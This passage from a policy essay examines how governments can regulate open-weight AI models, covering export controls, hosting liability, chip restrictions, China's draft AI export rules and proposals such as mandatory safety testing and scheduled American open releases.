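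Switching to a foreign model can also mean using a less capable one. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart found Kimi K3 much worse at hacking than the best American models, so a user who switched to K3 would have had a weaker tool for attacks. Moonshot's next model largely closed that gap.

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants other countries to use American models, so it would be useful for independent laboratories to repeat its tests. Open weights make this possible because any laboratory with enough hardware can run the same model.

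### What governments can still reach

Governments have much more control over closed models than over open ones. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the department itself has said potential access to a controlled item doesn't count as releasing it.

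The order worked because Anthropic ran every copy, which also gave foreign customers a reason to want their own copies. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), policy expert Saif Khan predicts that much of the world will come to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. Restrictions on closed models can therefore lead to displacement too.

Export controls on weights stop being useful once the weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the Biden administration adopted controls in January 2025 on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but excluded published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only "at the right chokepoints", meaning the places where a government can stop something.

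A ban on downloading foreign models would be hard to enforce and, according to Sharma, might be unlawful. Its scope would also be unclear. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a copy on an American company's own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban on only the original file would be easy to avoid, but a ban on every derivative would require officials to trace models whose origins are often undocumented. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

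A government can decide what runs on its own computers. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress had enacted by September 2026 worked through government purchasing. Such rules protect official data but don't stop private users from running the models.

K3 is so large that most people who want to use it need a company to host it. The administration has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which could put the largest models out of many users' reach. Such liability would have little effect on small models that run on a laptop, and customers could still try hosts abroad.

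Moonshot's licence gives the government another way to influence hosts. Companies with high revenue from hosting K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Sanctions could prevent American companies from making that agreement, which would keep K3 off some of the largest services without banning downloads. This wouldn't work for GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, because its standard open-source licence lets anyone host it without contacting the developer.

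Moonshot also sells access to its models, and revenue from those sales has reportedly tripled since K3 came out. The European Commission's penalties can hurt a company that has customers in Europe, even if it has no office there. The separate agreement for large hosts probably also disqualifies K3 from the EU's open-source exemption, so Moonshot would have to meet all the basic duties regardless of how much compute it used to train K3.

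The Commission has less influence over a developer with no European income, and no order can remove private copies. But if a foreign developer excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes responsible for it. European users may therefore still be subject to the rules after switching to a foreign model, which seriously weakens the displacement argument as applied to the EU.

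Sanctions could stop Americans from doing business with Moonshot. Putting Moonshot on the Commerce Department's Entity List would mainly restrict what others could export to it, such as advanced chips, and wouldn't by itself stop an American from downloading Kimi.

**Chips.** Developers need enormous numbers of chips to train frontier models, and the United States controls exports of many of the best ones. In November the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. It also put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based supplier of computing power, and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates what strict enforcement could do to the ratio between the computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese companies:

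| Scenario | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent chips through large American cloud providers | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 or 5 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement of controls | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 to 17 to 1 |

The ranges for 2030 depend mostly on how many chips China can make itself. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between the two scenarios.

Chip controls can slow the training of future models, but they don't affect published ones, and they restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones. Chinese developers have also adapted. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the chip shortage as a condition they now manage, although making models work on Chinese chips takes engineering time. The best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best closed ones in December, so the United States' large advantage in computing power hasn't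 given it a correspondingly long lead.

### Is China regulating its open models?

The displacement argument often depends on the assumption that China won't regulate its developers. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy to argue that the United States can't risk regulating AI because China won't. Chinese policy in 2026 partly supports that criticism.

In July, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, says the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging three-level system in which developers could freely release basic models, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

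On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of AI agents that serve defence or core government work, and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

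The draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases, so it can't affect models such as Kimi K3. It also excludes access through websites, apps and other online services, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. A Chinese company could therefore sell foreigners access to a model whose weights it wasn't allowed to send abroad. This would encourage companies to keep their most sensitive models closed, although the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

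Some companies also have commercial reasons to withhold their weights. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April report that several Chinese labs had begun to keep their newest weights private because they couldn't keep training expensive models and giving them away. But people have predicted a general retreat from open weights since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the releases kept coming. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the draft controls were still open for public comment.

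China has reasons to keep most models open. Cheung and Wang explain that open release helps make up for its shortage of computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for. China's rules serve its own security, so a model that passes a Chinese review could still worry another government. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither arrangement sets common tests yet. If the two governments agreed on such tests, users would have less reason to switch countries in search of laxer rules.

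### Other ways to keep users

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety tests for all models, whatever their origin. This would keep American developers from facing duties that their foreign competitors avoid. If a Chinese developer refused to take part, the government could test the published weights itself and tell hosting companies and buyers which models had failed. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) also calls for a policy between banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

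The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, would instead give American companies a reason to release more open-weight models. The leading labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Under the institute's proposal, any lab that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation.

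The schedule matters because American open releases are currently voluntary and irregular, so developers who build on them can't plan for the next one. Regular releases would give users an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, and competition between hosting companies would keep prices low. This trade would reward companies for publishing and keep the safety test, whereas an exemption only makes publishing cheaper.

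Unless Congress defined "capable", a lab could meet the schedule with models too weak to attract anyone, but a strict definition might lead labs to give up the antitrust protection. Evaluators might feel pressure to approve a model as its release date approached. Publishing the weights would also make distillation easier, since anyone could generate unlimited outputs on their own machines. Fear of distillation is one reason labs keep even their older models closed. University and volunteer groups would gain nothing directly, because they have little use for antitrust protection.
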